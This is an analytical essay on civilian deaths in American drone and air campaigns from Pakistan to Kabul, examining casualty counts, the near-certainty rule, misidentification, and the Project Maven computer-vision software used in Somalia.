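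Those rules are fairly cautious on paper, but their weakness is how little analysts knew about the people they were classifying. Leaked CIA records list some of the dead only as "other militants" or "foreign fighters". Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, recalled reading reports of 12 or 15 dead insurgents and thinking, "They could be insurgents, they could be cooks." A principal author of Obama's targeting rules told Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, in an interview for *Double Standards* (2021), that the American figures undercount civilian casualties.

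One attack makes the official minimum particularly hard to believe. In December 2009 an American strike on a camp in Yemen killed 41 civilians, about half of them children, according to an investigation that Serle cites. If the government's total includes all of them, its minimum leaves only 23 non-combatant deaths for the other 472 strikes.

Part of the gap may come from different counts of the dead, rather than different labels for them. The government's minimum for all deaths, including combatants, is 2,436, and the Bureau's is 2,753. The difference of 317 is almost the same as the difference of 316 between their minimums for civilian deaths. This may be a coincidence, but the figures would also look like this if the government had missed some deaths or the Bureau had counted people who did not die.

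Even the official minimum amounts to about one non-combatant death for every seven strikes. Common Dreams (2016) compared this with one for every 11 air strikes in Afghanistan in 2014, and suggested that the rate was higher partly because of the targets. Many of the strikes outside Afghanistan targeted senior commanders, and the proportionality rule allows attackers to accept more risk to civilians when they expect a greater military advantage.

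### Strikes and deaths in Pakistan

The table uses the Bureau's figures because the official ones are not broken down by year or country and so cannot show a trend. It combines the Bureau's *The Bush Years*, which describes each early strike, with its *Pakistan* summaries for 2009, 2010 and 2011. The row for 2012 to 2014 is the running total that Serle published in December 2015 minus the other rows.

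| Period | Strikes | Civilians reported killed | Deaths per strike | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2004 to 2006 | 6 | 97–113 | 16.2–18.8 | 17.5 |
| 2007 to 19 January 2009 | 45 | 70–219 | 1.6–4.9 | 3.2 |
| 2009, from 20 January | 52 | 100–210 | 1.9–4.0 | 3.0 |
| 2010 | 128 | 89–197 | 0.7–1.5 | 1.1 |
| 2011 | 75 | 52–152 | 0.7–2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2012 to 2014 | 102 | 13–69 | 0.1–0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2015 | 13 | 2–5 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.3 |

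A single strike greatly raises the average in the first row, which would otherwise be about five deaths per strike. In October 2006 missiles destroyed a religious school in Bajaur and killed 80 to 82 civilians, most of them children. A Pakistani newspaper printed the names and ages of 69 children. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, later maintained that the dead were militants in training.

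From 2009 to 2010, civilian deaths per strike fell by more than 60%. But the number of strikes rose to almost two and a half times its earlier level, so total civilian deaths fell only slightly, from 155 to 143 by midpoint estimates.

Strikes fell from 128 in 2010 to an average of 34 a year from 2012 to 2014, and civilian deaths per strike fell from 1.1 to 0.4. Total civilian deaths dropped from 143 to about 14 a year. The fall in the number of strikes alone would have reduced deaths to about 38 a year, and the fall in deaths per strike alone would have reduced them to about 51. Having fewer strikes therefore probably saved slightly more people than making each one less deadly, though the ranges are too wide to be sure of the exact split.

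The number of strikes fell for several reasons, none of which required better aim or judgment. The CIA paused its strikes for almost six months from December 2013 while Pakistan's government tried to negotiate with the Taliban. Pakistan's army then began a long offensive that pushed many militants into Afghanistan. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism also suggests that the United States needed its drones elsewhere.

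The data for Yemen are too poor for the same calculation. By November 2015 the Bureau had confirmed 107 to 127 drone strikes there, with 65 to 101 civilian deaths, or between 0.5 and 0.9 per strike. In 2015 there were about 20 strikes and one to seven civilian deaths. These totals leave out many unconfirmed attacks, so the apparent improvement may not be real. *Emerging From the Shadows*, the Bureau's review of 2012, described up to two thirds of that year's reported strikes and casualties as being in a "limbo of accountability".

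### The near-certainty rule

In May 2013 Obama announced the near-certainty rule for strikes outside declared war zones. Under the earlier standard, "reasonable certainty", officials could approve a strike they expected to kill some civilians. The new rule required officials to be nearly certain that they had identified the target correctly and that no civilian would die. The target also had to pose a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible.

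Unlike better guidance, the near-certainty rule was meant to prevent misidentification as well as collateral harm. Officials became less willing to approve "signature strikes", in which the CIA attacked people because they behaved like militants, without knowing who they were. Officials could once have approved a strike on young men because they were doing jumping jacks at a suspected training camp.

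Raman and colleagues tried to measure the rule's effect in Pakistan using the Bureau's data. Former officials told them that the government had begun to apply the stricter standard well before the speech, so they put the change at July 2011. Then they fitted one straight line to monthly civilian deaths before that date and another to the deaths after it, and measured the gap between the two lines where they meet the cutoff. In simplified form, the model is

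deaths in month t = a + b × t + J × R + c × t × R

Here t is the number of months since July 2011, and R is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The slope of the line is b before the change and b + c after it. J is the sudden jump, which is the estimated effect of the rule. This method, regression discontinuity in time, assumes that everything else that affects civilian deaths changes gradually. Better cameras, more experienced crews and more cautious militants should then alter the trend gradually without causing a sudden jump.

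The table gives the estimated jumps for two windows of time around the cutoff, with the study's most cautious p-value for each. A p-value is the probability of a jump at least this large if there had been no real change. Researchers conventionally want it to be below 0.05.

| Outcome | Window of 16 to 22 months | p | Window of 48 months | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths per month | −12.6 | 0.07 | −8.5 | 0.14 |
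| Civilian deaths per strike | −2.2 | 0.10 | −1.1 | 0.23 |
| Militants' share of the dead | +20 points | 0.09 | +12 points | 0.15 |

Two less cautious versions of the same test give p-values between 0.015 and 0.144, half of them below 0.05. Raman and colleagues conclude that the rule prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, or two per strike. They found no similar sudden change in the number of strikes, the number of militants killed, or the weather, which they checked as a control. When they left out the period between July 2011 and the speech, the estimate rose to about 15 deaths prevented a month.

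The raw totals point the same way. Before July 2011 the study has 607 civilian deaths in 263 strikes, or 2.3 per strike. Afterwards it has 90 in 167, or 0.5 per strike. (These add up to 430 strikes, although elsewhere the paper puts the dataset at 351.)

The evidence for an effect per strike is weaker than that contrast suggests. When Raman and colleagues looked at individual strikes instead of monthly totals, they found no significant jump at the cutoff. They had also chosen the cutoff, July 2011, partly by searching the casualty data for the month when the trend broke. Testing for a jump at a date chosen this way makes a chance fluctuation look more convincing than it should.

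A few days with many deaths can also change the result. In March 2011, four months before the cutoff, a drone fired on a jirga, a meeting of tribal elders, in Datta Khel. It was one of the deadliest attacks of the campaign, and the method gives most weight to the months closest to the cutoff.

The biggest problem is that much of the improvement came too early for the near-certainty rule to explain it. The steep fall in harm per strike between 2009 and 2010 is easier to explain by gradual changes. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, credits the rule but also the arrival of more Reapers, better training for their crews, and more analysts and linguists. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that militants may have changed their behaviour and that the most important targets were already dead.

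This also affects their estimate that the rule saved 320 civilians. They assumed that without it, later strikes would have killed civilians at the same rate as Obama's earlier ones, which they put at 2.8 per strike. The Bureau's totals imply a lower rate. Removing the 51 strikes under President George W. Bush from the study's figures for the period before July 2011 leaves about 358 civilian deaths in 212 strikes, or 1.7 per strike. At that rate, the 167 later strikes would have killed about 282 civilians instead of 90, and the rule would have saved about 190. At the 2010 rate of 1.1, it would have saved just under 100.

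The rule probably saved lives, though perhaps fewer than the study estimates. The CIA flew Predators and Reapers both before and after the rule, and no new aircraft or missile in the summer of 2011 could explain a sudden fall in deaths. If deaths did fall suddenly, the most likely cause is that officials began rejecting strikes they would once have approved.

The speech is a poor dividing line because civilian deaths had already fallen before it. Bennett-Jones reports 371 strikes in Pakistan and 416 to 953 civilian deaths before the speech, and 42 strikes and zero to six civilian deaths after it. But the Bureau's first count for 2012 included only seven civilians among at least 246 dead. Its later analysis, which Informed Comment (2014) republished, found that reported civilian casualties were higher in the six months after the speech than in the six months before.

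The rule also could not make up for the limits of a drone's sensors. In January 2015 a CIA signature strike in Pakistan killed two hostages held by al-Qaeda, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Officials may have been nearly certain that no civilians were there, but the hostages were in a basement, where the drone's infrared camera could not detect their body heat.

### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

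When Obama announced the rule, he also claimed that conventional air power and missiles were "far less precise than drones" and likely to cause more civilian casualties. Lawrence Lewis, a researcher at CNA, used classified military data to compare drone strikes with attacks by crewed aircraft in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. The drone strikes were "an order of magnitude more likely" to cause civilian casualties per engagement, according to the study's summary, quoted in Kelly's *Drones Far Deadlier to Civilians Than Conventional Aircraft*.

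An order of magnitude means roughly ten times. The figure is for the chance that an attack harms any civilians, which is not the same as the number who die. Suppose crewed aircraft harmed civilians in one of every 200 engagements and drones in one of every 20. Drones would then be ten times as likely to cause harm, although 95% of their attacks would harm no civilians. (These rates are invented, because the real ones are classified.)

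The finding counts against the view that more time to watch a target leads to fewer mistakes. Poor aim is an unlikely explanation, because drones carry guided missiles with fairly small warheads. The cause is more likely to be how crews and commanders interpreted what they saw, or which missions they gave to drones.

Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who then led the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, discussed the result in a military journal. "Drones aren't magically better at avoiding civilians than fighter jets," Holewinski said. She attributed the result to the clear directives and training that pilots of crewed jets had received on protecting civilians, which she said had lowered civilian casualty rates from their strikes.

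Looser rules of engagement cannot easily explain the difference, because they applied to crewed aircraft as well as drones. In that period General David Petraeus reversed restrictions on air strikes that his predecessor, Stanley McChrystal, had introduced to reduce civilian deaths, and the number of missions nearly doubled.

The difference in missions is harder to rule out as an explanation. If commanders used drones mainly to hunt individual insurgents in villages, and jets mainly against fighters in open country, drones would harm civilians more often even with equally good crews. A fair comparison would match attacks by type of target, location and urgency. The public summary does not show whether Lewis did this, so the tenfold figure is good evidence that drones are not inherently safer, but weaker evidence that they are inherently more dangerous.

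Lewis concluded in a 2014 report for CNA that data from both Pakistan and Afghanistan pointed to more civilian casualties than official statements suggested. There is also evidence that orders affected the toll from air strikes in general. *From Principle to Practice*, a study of American strategy in Afghanistan, found that the military made a serious effort to reduce the risk to civilians only when its doctrine called for winning over the population. Outside pressure for more openness had little immediate effect there. Obama, by contrast, said of the drone campaign that criticism from Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International had helped to keep officials "on their toes".

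### Whether low risk led to more strikes

Drones might protect civilians in each attack but still do more harm overall if they make leaders more willing to attack. Raman and colleagues call this a moral hazard. A president who sends soldiers or pilots into hostile territory may have to explain their deaths or capture, while a lost drone costs only money. Obama authorised strikes outside declared war zones at ten times Bush's rate, and later worried that the "machinery of it started becoming too easy".

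Low risk to drone crews makes frequent strikes possible, but the number of strikes also depends on the targets available and on what the government will approve. Bergen, of New America, told a Senate committee in 2013 that the pace of strikes in Pakistan had risen from one every 40 days under Bush to one every four days by mid-2011. That rise is consistent with low risk leading to more strikes, but there were other reasons for it. At times in 2006 the CIA had only three working Predators in Pakistan, and in the early years Pakistani intelligence insisted on approving every strike. The increase also began in 2008, before Obama took office. Strikes in Pakistan later fell from 128 in 2010 to 25 in 2014, although drones were just as safe for their crews.

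Survey experiments can isolate the effect of risk better than the history can, at least on public opinion. The political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran a series of them for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). They gave Americans descriptions of possible military operations and randomly varied the details, including whether the United States would use drones or send ground troops, so differences in support between the groups can be attributed to those details. People were generally more willing to support an operation that used drones than one that used ground troops.

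This supports one link in the argument, since a president who expects less opposition at home has one less reason not to order a strike. It does not show that any president ordered one for that reason. Most respondents had no responsibility for the result and no intelligence briefing. A preference for drones over ground troops may also be mainly a preference for air power, which long predates drones.

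Defenders of the strikes reply that the realistic alternative was a ground offensive, which would have killed or displaced many more people. If a single offensive would have killed 1,000 civilians, that would exceed the Bureau's highest estimate of civilian deaths for the entire drone campaign in Pakistan up to November 2015, which is 965. War on the Rocks also cites support for the strikes among people living in the tribal areas. Raids by small teams could kill civilians too. In January 2006, an apparent American special forces raid in North Waziristan killed eight people, three or four of them civilians.

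It is hard to show that drones prevented a ground offensive. After ten years of drone strikes, Pakistan's army still went into North Waziristan in 2014 and drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. Pakistani jets bombed the area, and American drone strikes continued during the operation. The drones added to the ground war in that case, though they may well have replaced one in other years. Nobody can count how many deaths they prevented if they did.

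The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* describes research using mobile phone data, which found that drone strikes in Yemen caused widespread displacement even when they killed no civilians. Casualty counts don't include the people who fled, though a drone strike probably displaced far fewer people than an advancing army would.

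## The air war against Islamic State and the Kabul strike of 2021

In 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State seized much of Iraq and Syria, including Mosul and Raqqa. An American-led coalition began bombing it that August, while Iraqi, Kurdish and Syrian Arab forces did most of the ground fighting. Obama called the bombing the most precise air campaign in history. The near-certainty rule applied to strikes outside war zones, so in this campaign an officer needed only "reasonable certainty" that a target served the enemy.

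Most of the bombs were guided. In five months of fighting around the Syrian town of Kobani, RAND, an American research organisation, counted 1,700 guided munitions among 2,025 weapons, or 84%. The effort to spare civilians ran down American stocks of guided munitions, according to RAND's history of the campaign, *The Air War Against the Islamic State* (Wasser, Pettyjohn and colleagues, 2021). Since aiming was largely solved, most of the civilian deaths must have had causes other than poor aim.

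### Strikes and deaths, 2014 to 2019

By early 2019 the coalition had carried out 32,678 strikes on about 81,000 targets with more than 117,000 weapons, according to the RAND figures in Air Force Times' *Air war against ISIS holds lessons for future battles* (2021). An average strike therefore involved two or three targets and three or four weapons. Aircraft dropped 39,584 weapons in 2017, the peak year, and 8,335 in 2018.

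The coalition's count of the civilians it had killed kept rising after the bombing slowed. It acknowledged 1,190 deaths in a statement that the Syrian National Coalition, an opposition group, relayed in early 2019. The figure rose to at least 1,321 by mid-2019 and 1,417 by late 2021.

Airwars estimated that coalition attacks had probably killed between 8,175 and 13,051 civilians by the end of June 2019. Local sources alleged between 19,048 and 29,324 deaths, so Airwars had discounted many of the claims it found. Airwars' *Five years of war and ISIS is defeated as a territorial entity* (2019) reports 34,402 air and artillery strikes over almost the same period. That gives about four civilian deaths per hundred strikes using the coalition's count of deaths, and 24 to 38 using Airwars' estimate.

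### A survey of 103 bombed sites

Both totals rely mostly on evidence gathered from a distance, such as aerial video or local news reports. For *The Uncounted*, the journalists Khan and Gopal (2017) visited 103 sites in northern Iraq that aircraft had bombed under Islamic State's rule. These were all such sites in three places the group had recently lost: the centre of the small town of Shura, the centre of the larger town of Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded district of eastern Mosul.

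At each site they interviewed witnesses and officials, looked for bomb fragments and compared satellite pictures from before and after. They also went door to door to map the houses and offices that Islamic State had used. They gave all the coordinates to the coalition's air headquarters in Qatar, because Iraq's air force had bombed the same places.

Analysts in Qatar classed 30 of the sites as probable coalition strikes because their logs showed a strike within 50 metres. Six of these strikes killed at least 21 civilians between them. But the logs were unreliable. They placed the nearest strike to Qaiyara's water plant 600 metres away, although the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. When Khan and Gopal widened the limit to 600 metres, they counted 65 strikes, of which 15 had killed at least 54 civilians. Civilians were killed in 20% of the strikes counted within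 50 metres and 23% of those counted within 600 metres.

The coalition reported that 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or one in 157. Khan and Gopal's figure of one in five is 31 times as high.

Thirty strikes is a small sample. If they were a random draw, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 37%, though even 10% is about 15 times the official rate. A more serious problem is that the survey covered only built-up places, while the official rate also includes strikes on trucks and trenches in open country, where few civilians would have been nearby. This difference must explain some of the gap. On the other hand, Khan and Gopal left out western Mosul, which may have had the most civilian deaths of the war, and all strikes after December 2016, when more ground commanders gained the power to call them in.

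Qaiyara allows a comparison within one place. Khan and Gopal found that 13 of the 40 air strikes on the town centre had killed a total of 43 civilians. The coalition acknowledged one civilian death in or near the town, and the Iraqi Air Force acknowledged none. (Islamic State executed 18 civilians there in the same two years, according to Iraqi police.)

About a third of the deadly strikes in the survey hit close to an Islamic State target. For about half of the deadly strikes, Khan and Gopal could find no such target nearby. In one case, an informant saw a mortar under some trees near Qaiyara's rail yard and reported its position. The mortar was gone by the time aircraft attacked, and the bombs killed five members of a family in a nearby house.

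In September 2015 the coalition bombed two neighbouring houses in Mosul and posted the video online, describing it as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. The houses belonged to Basim Razzo, who worked for a telecoms company, and his brother. The bombs killed Razzo's brother, wife, daughter and nephew.

An informant had apparently confused the houses with a compound next door that Islamic State had once used. A drone then filmed the property for a total of 95 minutes over three days. Analysts saw no weapons, but noted that Islamic State fighters kept theirs out of sight. They saw men opening a gate to let in guests, and thought this was consistent with a headquarters. They saw no women or children outdoors, but most of the filming took place in the afternoon heat, in a city where women rarely went out for fear of the religious police. The family could probably have done little on camera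 to prove that they were civilians. A military investigation later concluded that the targeting process was sound.

### The Pentagon's files on civilian casualties

After requests and lawsuits, the Pentagon gave The New York Times 1,311 of its confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties between 2014 and early 2018. Officials had judged 216 of the reports credible. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) analysed the causes of the casualties and compared the assessments with what reporters found at the sites. For 35 of the credible reports, reporters could find both the exact site and surviving witnesses.

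The table gives the shares Khan published. One strike can have several causes, so a column can add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Credible cases in the files | Casualties the military acknowledged | Cases at sites visited | Casualties at sites visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers mistook civilians for fighters | 4% | – | 17% | nearly a third |
| Attackers failed to detect civilians | a fifth | slightly under a fifth | 37% | nearly three quarters |
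| Civilians entered the area after launch | more than half | 10% | – | – |
| The target set off a second explosion | – | nearly a third | – | half |

Misidentification was about four times as common at the sites as in the files. Lawrence Lewis, who had earlier compared drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan, had warned with a colleague in a footnote to a Pentagon study that the military would systematically undercount such mistakes with few troops on the ground. Investigators visited the site in only one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. Otherwise they relied heavily on aerial video, often the same kind that had misled the people who ordered the strike.

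In an extreme example, an American special operations unit bombed what it believed were three staging areas in Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, in July 2016 and reported 85 dead fighters. After reports of a massacre, the military accepted that seven to 24 civilians might have been "intermixed" with the fighters. Khan found that the targets were houses where villagers had gone each night to escape the fighting, and that more than 120 of them had died.

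Khan found misidentification just as often in strikes that the military had planned well in advance, so hurry was not the main reason for these mistakes. In Afghanistan in 2006 and 2007, by contrast, planned strikes rarely caused collateral damage. One possible reason planning did not reduce misidentification is that planners use the extra time mainly for collateral damage estimates, which assume that the target is the right one.

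Many other civilians died in strikes on real targets. In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija, using an American plan. Planners had adjusted the weapons until their model predicted no civilian deaths, but they didn't know that displaced families were living in the industrial area. The strike set off the explosives inside the factory. The shock wave reached more than 750 feet, and as many as 70 people died. In March 2017 an attack on two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that the attackers didn't know about and killed at least 103 civilians.

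Military officials often attribute civilian deaths to people walking or driving into the target area at the last moment. Such cases were common but accounted for only a tenth of acknowledged casualties. Wider camera views or a second drone might have prevented some of these deaths, though drones were in short supply.

The site visits are limited evidence. If the shares refer to the 35 credible sites, 17% is just six cases. Reporters could also find survivors more easily after some strikes than others. The Pentagon's files are incomplete too, since at least 1,555 more assessments exist. Still, the visits are better evidence of who was in a building than aerial video.

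Lewis, like Conetta, thought the military had taken advantage of better weapons to carry out riskier attacks. "We don't use them to buy down risk for civilians," he told Khan.

### Siege and choice of weapon in Raqqa

In Raqqa, Islamic State's Syrian capital, the coalition had the equipment to strike precisely. Some Syrian fighters carried tablets that recorded GPS coordinates, and aircraft had small bombs designed for crowded areas. One drone pilot said a Reaper could hit a sniper in a window.

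The battle for Raqqa lasted from June to October 2017. The Pentagon concluded that air strikes had killed 231 civilians, according to Wasser and colleagues. PAX and Airwars' *Through the Rubble* (2020) estimates that coalition actions probably killed at least 1,600. Amnesty International and Airwars verified 641 of the deaths on the ground, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022). A later RAND study found that the battle left 60% to 80% of the city uninhabitable, according to CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians*.

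The Pentagon had asked RAND to find out what went wrong. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 80 people, including commanders, pilots and aid workers, according to Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently's *Civilian Casualties*. They did not accuse the coalition of breaking the law of war. They mostly blamed conditions in the city and poor intelligence, as Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reports, but also criticised several of the coalition's choices.

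RAND thought the decision to encircle the city had probably increased civilian harm. A siege leaves fighters with no way out and makes it harder for civilians to leave, so bombs fall on a place still full of people. The decision to rely on air power with only a small ground force lowered the risk to American troops but raised it for civilians, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and allies didn't do enough to lessen civilian casualties*. More troops in better positions could have told aircrews where civilians were and where Islamic State was using them as shields, Baldor reports for the Associated Press.

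Drones could not make up for the lack of troops. One commander told Wasser and colleagues that drones could not see civilians hiding inside buildings, and that tall buildings on both sides of a street hid people's movements. In one attack, bombs destroyed a five-storey block and killed at least 32 people from families sheltering in its basement, 20 of them children.

RAND recommended more selective air strikes and weapons that scatter fewer fragments, neither of which requires better aim. A bomb that lands exactly on a sniper's position can still bring down the floors below, while a weapon with a smaller blast might not. The coalition also fired more artillery in Raqqa than in its earlier battles, so air strikes don't account for all the damage.

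RAND's conclusions are expert judgments, because nobody can observe the same battle without the siege. A gap in the siege lines would have let fighters escape as well as civilians. Local forces would often advance only with aircraft overhead, so fewer strikes might also have slowed them and left civilians under Islamic State for longer. But a different plan using the same guided bombs could have killed fewer people.

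### The strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021

The best-known recent American misidentification happened in Afghanistan during the final days of the withdrawal. A suicide bomber had just killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. The Associated Press reported in TribLive that American forces were receiving many warnings of further attacks.

One warning concerned a white Toyota Corolla. Officers believed they had found the car and had to hit it before it got closer to the airport, according to The Post Millennial's *Pentagon watchdog investigation finds no evidence of misconduct in Afghan airstrike*. The car was a common model, and its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021).

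The U.S. military watched Ahmadi by drone for eight hours and, as in the Razzo case, interpreted what it saw to fit what it already believed. It launched a missile when he reached the family's home. CBS News reported that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but that nobody noticed at the time. The missile killed Ahmadi, a cousin, Ahmadi's 20-year-old son and seven children aged two to 16, whose names were published by CIVIC, the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

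The Pentagon defended the strike for almost three weeks. Officials said it had destroyed a vehicle full of explosives, until a New York Times investigation found that the dead were one family. On 17 September the head of Central Command called the strike a "tragic mistake" (Michigan Public, 2021).

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then led a review. His team interviewed 29 people, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), and examined the data and messages the strike team had used. He found no crime or negligence by any individual, and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing an "aggregate process breakdown".

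According to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said pointed out that the review had weeks to study the data, while the strike team had only hours. That is a fair defence of the people involved, but lack of time was probably not the whole problem. The team's eight hours were about five times as long as the drone filmed the Razzo houses. In December 2016 the coalition watched a building in Raqqa for six hours, wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests, and killed at least seven civilians, according to documents that Airwars examined.

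Long observation may still prevent many mistakes. When a crew sees that a suspect is harmless, it doesn't strike and nobody investigates, so the record contains only the failures. Observation probably helps most when someone is assigned to look for evidence that the suspect is harmless. The Pentagon keeps Said's full report secret, and The Intercept (2021) notes that Said did not share the specific intelligence behind the strike, so outsiders can't judge how strong the original warning was.

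### How often people choose the wrong target

Estimates of how often misidentification occurred differ widely. Misidentification played a part in 4% of the credible cases in the Pentagon's files and 17% of the cases that reporters checked on the ground. In Khan and Gopal's earlier survey, about half of the deadly strikes had no discernible target nearby.

The survey has the fairest selection of strikes, because Khan and Gopal visited every bombed site in an area whether or not anyone had complained. It may overcount misidentifications, since fighters could have used a house and left no trace. The 17% figure may undercount them, because it appears to come from cases the military had already accepted, and the military was more likely to miss a misidentification. The true share of deadly strikes that involved misidentification probably lies between a sixth and a half.

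At the sites reporters visited, strikes on misidentified targets also killed or injured more than twice as many people, on average, as other strikes. They made up 17% of cases but nearly a third of casualties. Most of the remaining casualties came from strikes that set off a second explosion or in which the attackers failed to detect civilians.

Comparing a machine with people requires m, the share of all strikes that hit a misidentified target. The survey allows a rough guess. If one strike in five killed civilians, and half of those had no discernible target, about one strike in ten was a deadly misidentification. This figure covers only three built-up places, may include strikes by Iraq's own aircraft, and leaves out mistaken strikes that killed nobody. The rate was probably lower for the whole campaign, which included many attacks in open country.

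Some of these errors look like ones that software could catch, though Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, began only in 2017. In Ramadi in 2015, the attackers saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building and bombed it. Analysts who later watched the video on a 62-inch screen recognised the object as a child. In Mosul in 2017, the video showed people on a pavement beside a suspected car bomb, but nobody mentioned them in the messages before the strike. A program that marked every person in the picture might have helped in both cases and in Kabul.

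Better use of existing records alone could have prevented other errors. After a strike on a supposed explosives factory near Raqqa, Syria, killed nine civilians, analysts looked at six months of earlier images and concluded that the building was more likely a cotton gin. In Tabqa, the military bombed two supposed headquarters, each based on a single months-old report. A simple database could have flagged the age of those reports and the lack of a second source.

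Better image recognition would not have been enough in many of the deadliest cases, although supporters of automation infer from such failures that machines would judge better than soldiers. Ordinary cameras cannot see through a roof or a market awning. At Tokhar, where the villagers were asleep indoors, a program that searched the video for civilians might have found none and made the attackers more confident. Residents said that drones had flown over the hamlet for weeks, so a system that tracked people's movements over many days might have detected families walking to the same four houses every night, but analysts would still have had to understand why they went there.

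## Computer vision in American strikes on Somalia, 2017 to 2019

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to build software that could pick out people and vehicles in drone video. By December the first version had reached American special forces in Somalia, who were fighting the jihadist group al-Shabaab. Somalia is therefore one of the earliest places where we can compare civilian deaths before and after a force began using AI to find targets. Civilian deaths rose, but so did the number of strikes, and the American government had loosened its rules for strikes in 2017.

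### What the software did with drone video

Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, founded Maven with a Department of Defense memo. Its first task was to help analyse drone video, or automate the analysis, for the war against Islamic State. Drones were recording far more than anyone could watch. A team working around the clock got through only a fraction of one drone's data, according to Allen (2017) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Much of the work consisted of counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of Maven, describes five people staring at a screen all day and still missing a lot in the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

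The software used computer vision, learning to recognise objects from pictures that people had labelled. Allen reports that Maven's first training sets required more than 150,000 labelled images. The Department of Defense wanted the software to detect 38 classes of object. When it recognised one, it drew a box around the object and tracked it across the screen. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) explains that a second program, Minotaur, worked out the object's coordinates and placed it on a map. Analysts corrected mistakes and could press a button marked "Train AI" to improve the algorithm with their corrections.

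The software drew boxes around people, but analysts still had to work out whether each person was a fighter or a civilian, and an officer still had to approve the strike. The software could reduce collateral deaths by revealing a bystander the analysts had missed. It could reduce misidentification only indirectly, by giving analysts more time to identify people. It could also increase the number of strikes by revealing targets that nobody had noticed.

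Allen writes that experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a problem where lives were not at stake, and counting cars seemed to qualify. But drone video can also help analysts decide whether someone is taking part in hostilities, so a tool for counting objects in that video could easily support targeting too.

Officials described the first trial as a success, with accuracy rising from about 60% to 80% in just over a week. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the special forces in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some use out of it. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

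Shabibi reports that Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating the software, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. Manson adds that mistakes there carried less operational risk, presumably to the military and not to Somalis.

The software may have contributed little to many of the strikes that followed. In spring 2018 it was processing video from the ScanEagle, a small unarmed drone, and the team still planned to add the larger Predators and Reapers later that year, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* (2018).

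### Strikes and deaths before and after December 2017

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars' records to compare the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia with the two years after. The death counts in the table are minimums.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
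| Civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.5 times |

Most of the increase in deaths follows from the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, the 89 additional strikes would have killed about 35 more civilians. The other 19 of the 54 extra deaths come from the higher rate. (Applying the higher rate to the original 64 strikes first, and then adding the new strikes, attributes 46 deaths to volume and eight to the rate.)

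Total deaths would have stayed at 25 only if deaths per strike had fallen by 58%, to 0.16. Instead they rose by about a third. Maven could still have saved lives if even more people would have died without it, but the totals give no evidence of this.

The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be chance, because the sample is small. Nine of the earlier strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, compared with about 32 of the later ones (slightly more than one in five). If the true share had been the same in both periods, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the share runs from a fall of a quarter to almost a tripling. The share would have had to fall by 58% to offset the increase in the number of strikes, and a fall that large is very unlikely because it lies well outside the interval.

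The death rate is just as sensitive to small changes in the data. On 6 December 2017 a vehicle carrying al-Shabaab fighters exploded and killed five civilians, two of them children. Amnesty International attributed the explosion to an apparent American air strike, while US Africa Command denied carrying out any strike in the area that day, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Airwars divides its two periods in the same month. Moving one strike with five deaths from the later period to the earlier one would shrink the rise in deaths per strike from 32% to about 5%. Moving such a strike from the earlier period to the later one would increase the rise to about 70%.

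The comparison also seems to include some of Airwars' weaker reports. Its two minimums add up to 104 deaths over four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for all the years since 2007 when it counts only incidents graded "fair" or "confirmed". The same page lists at least 244 alleged deaths.

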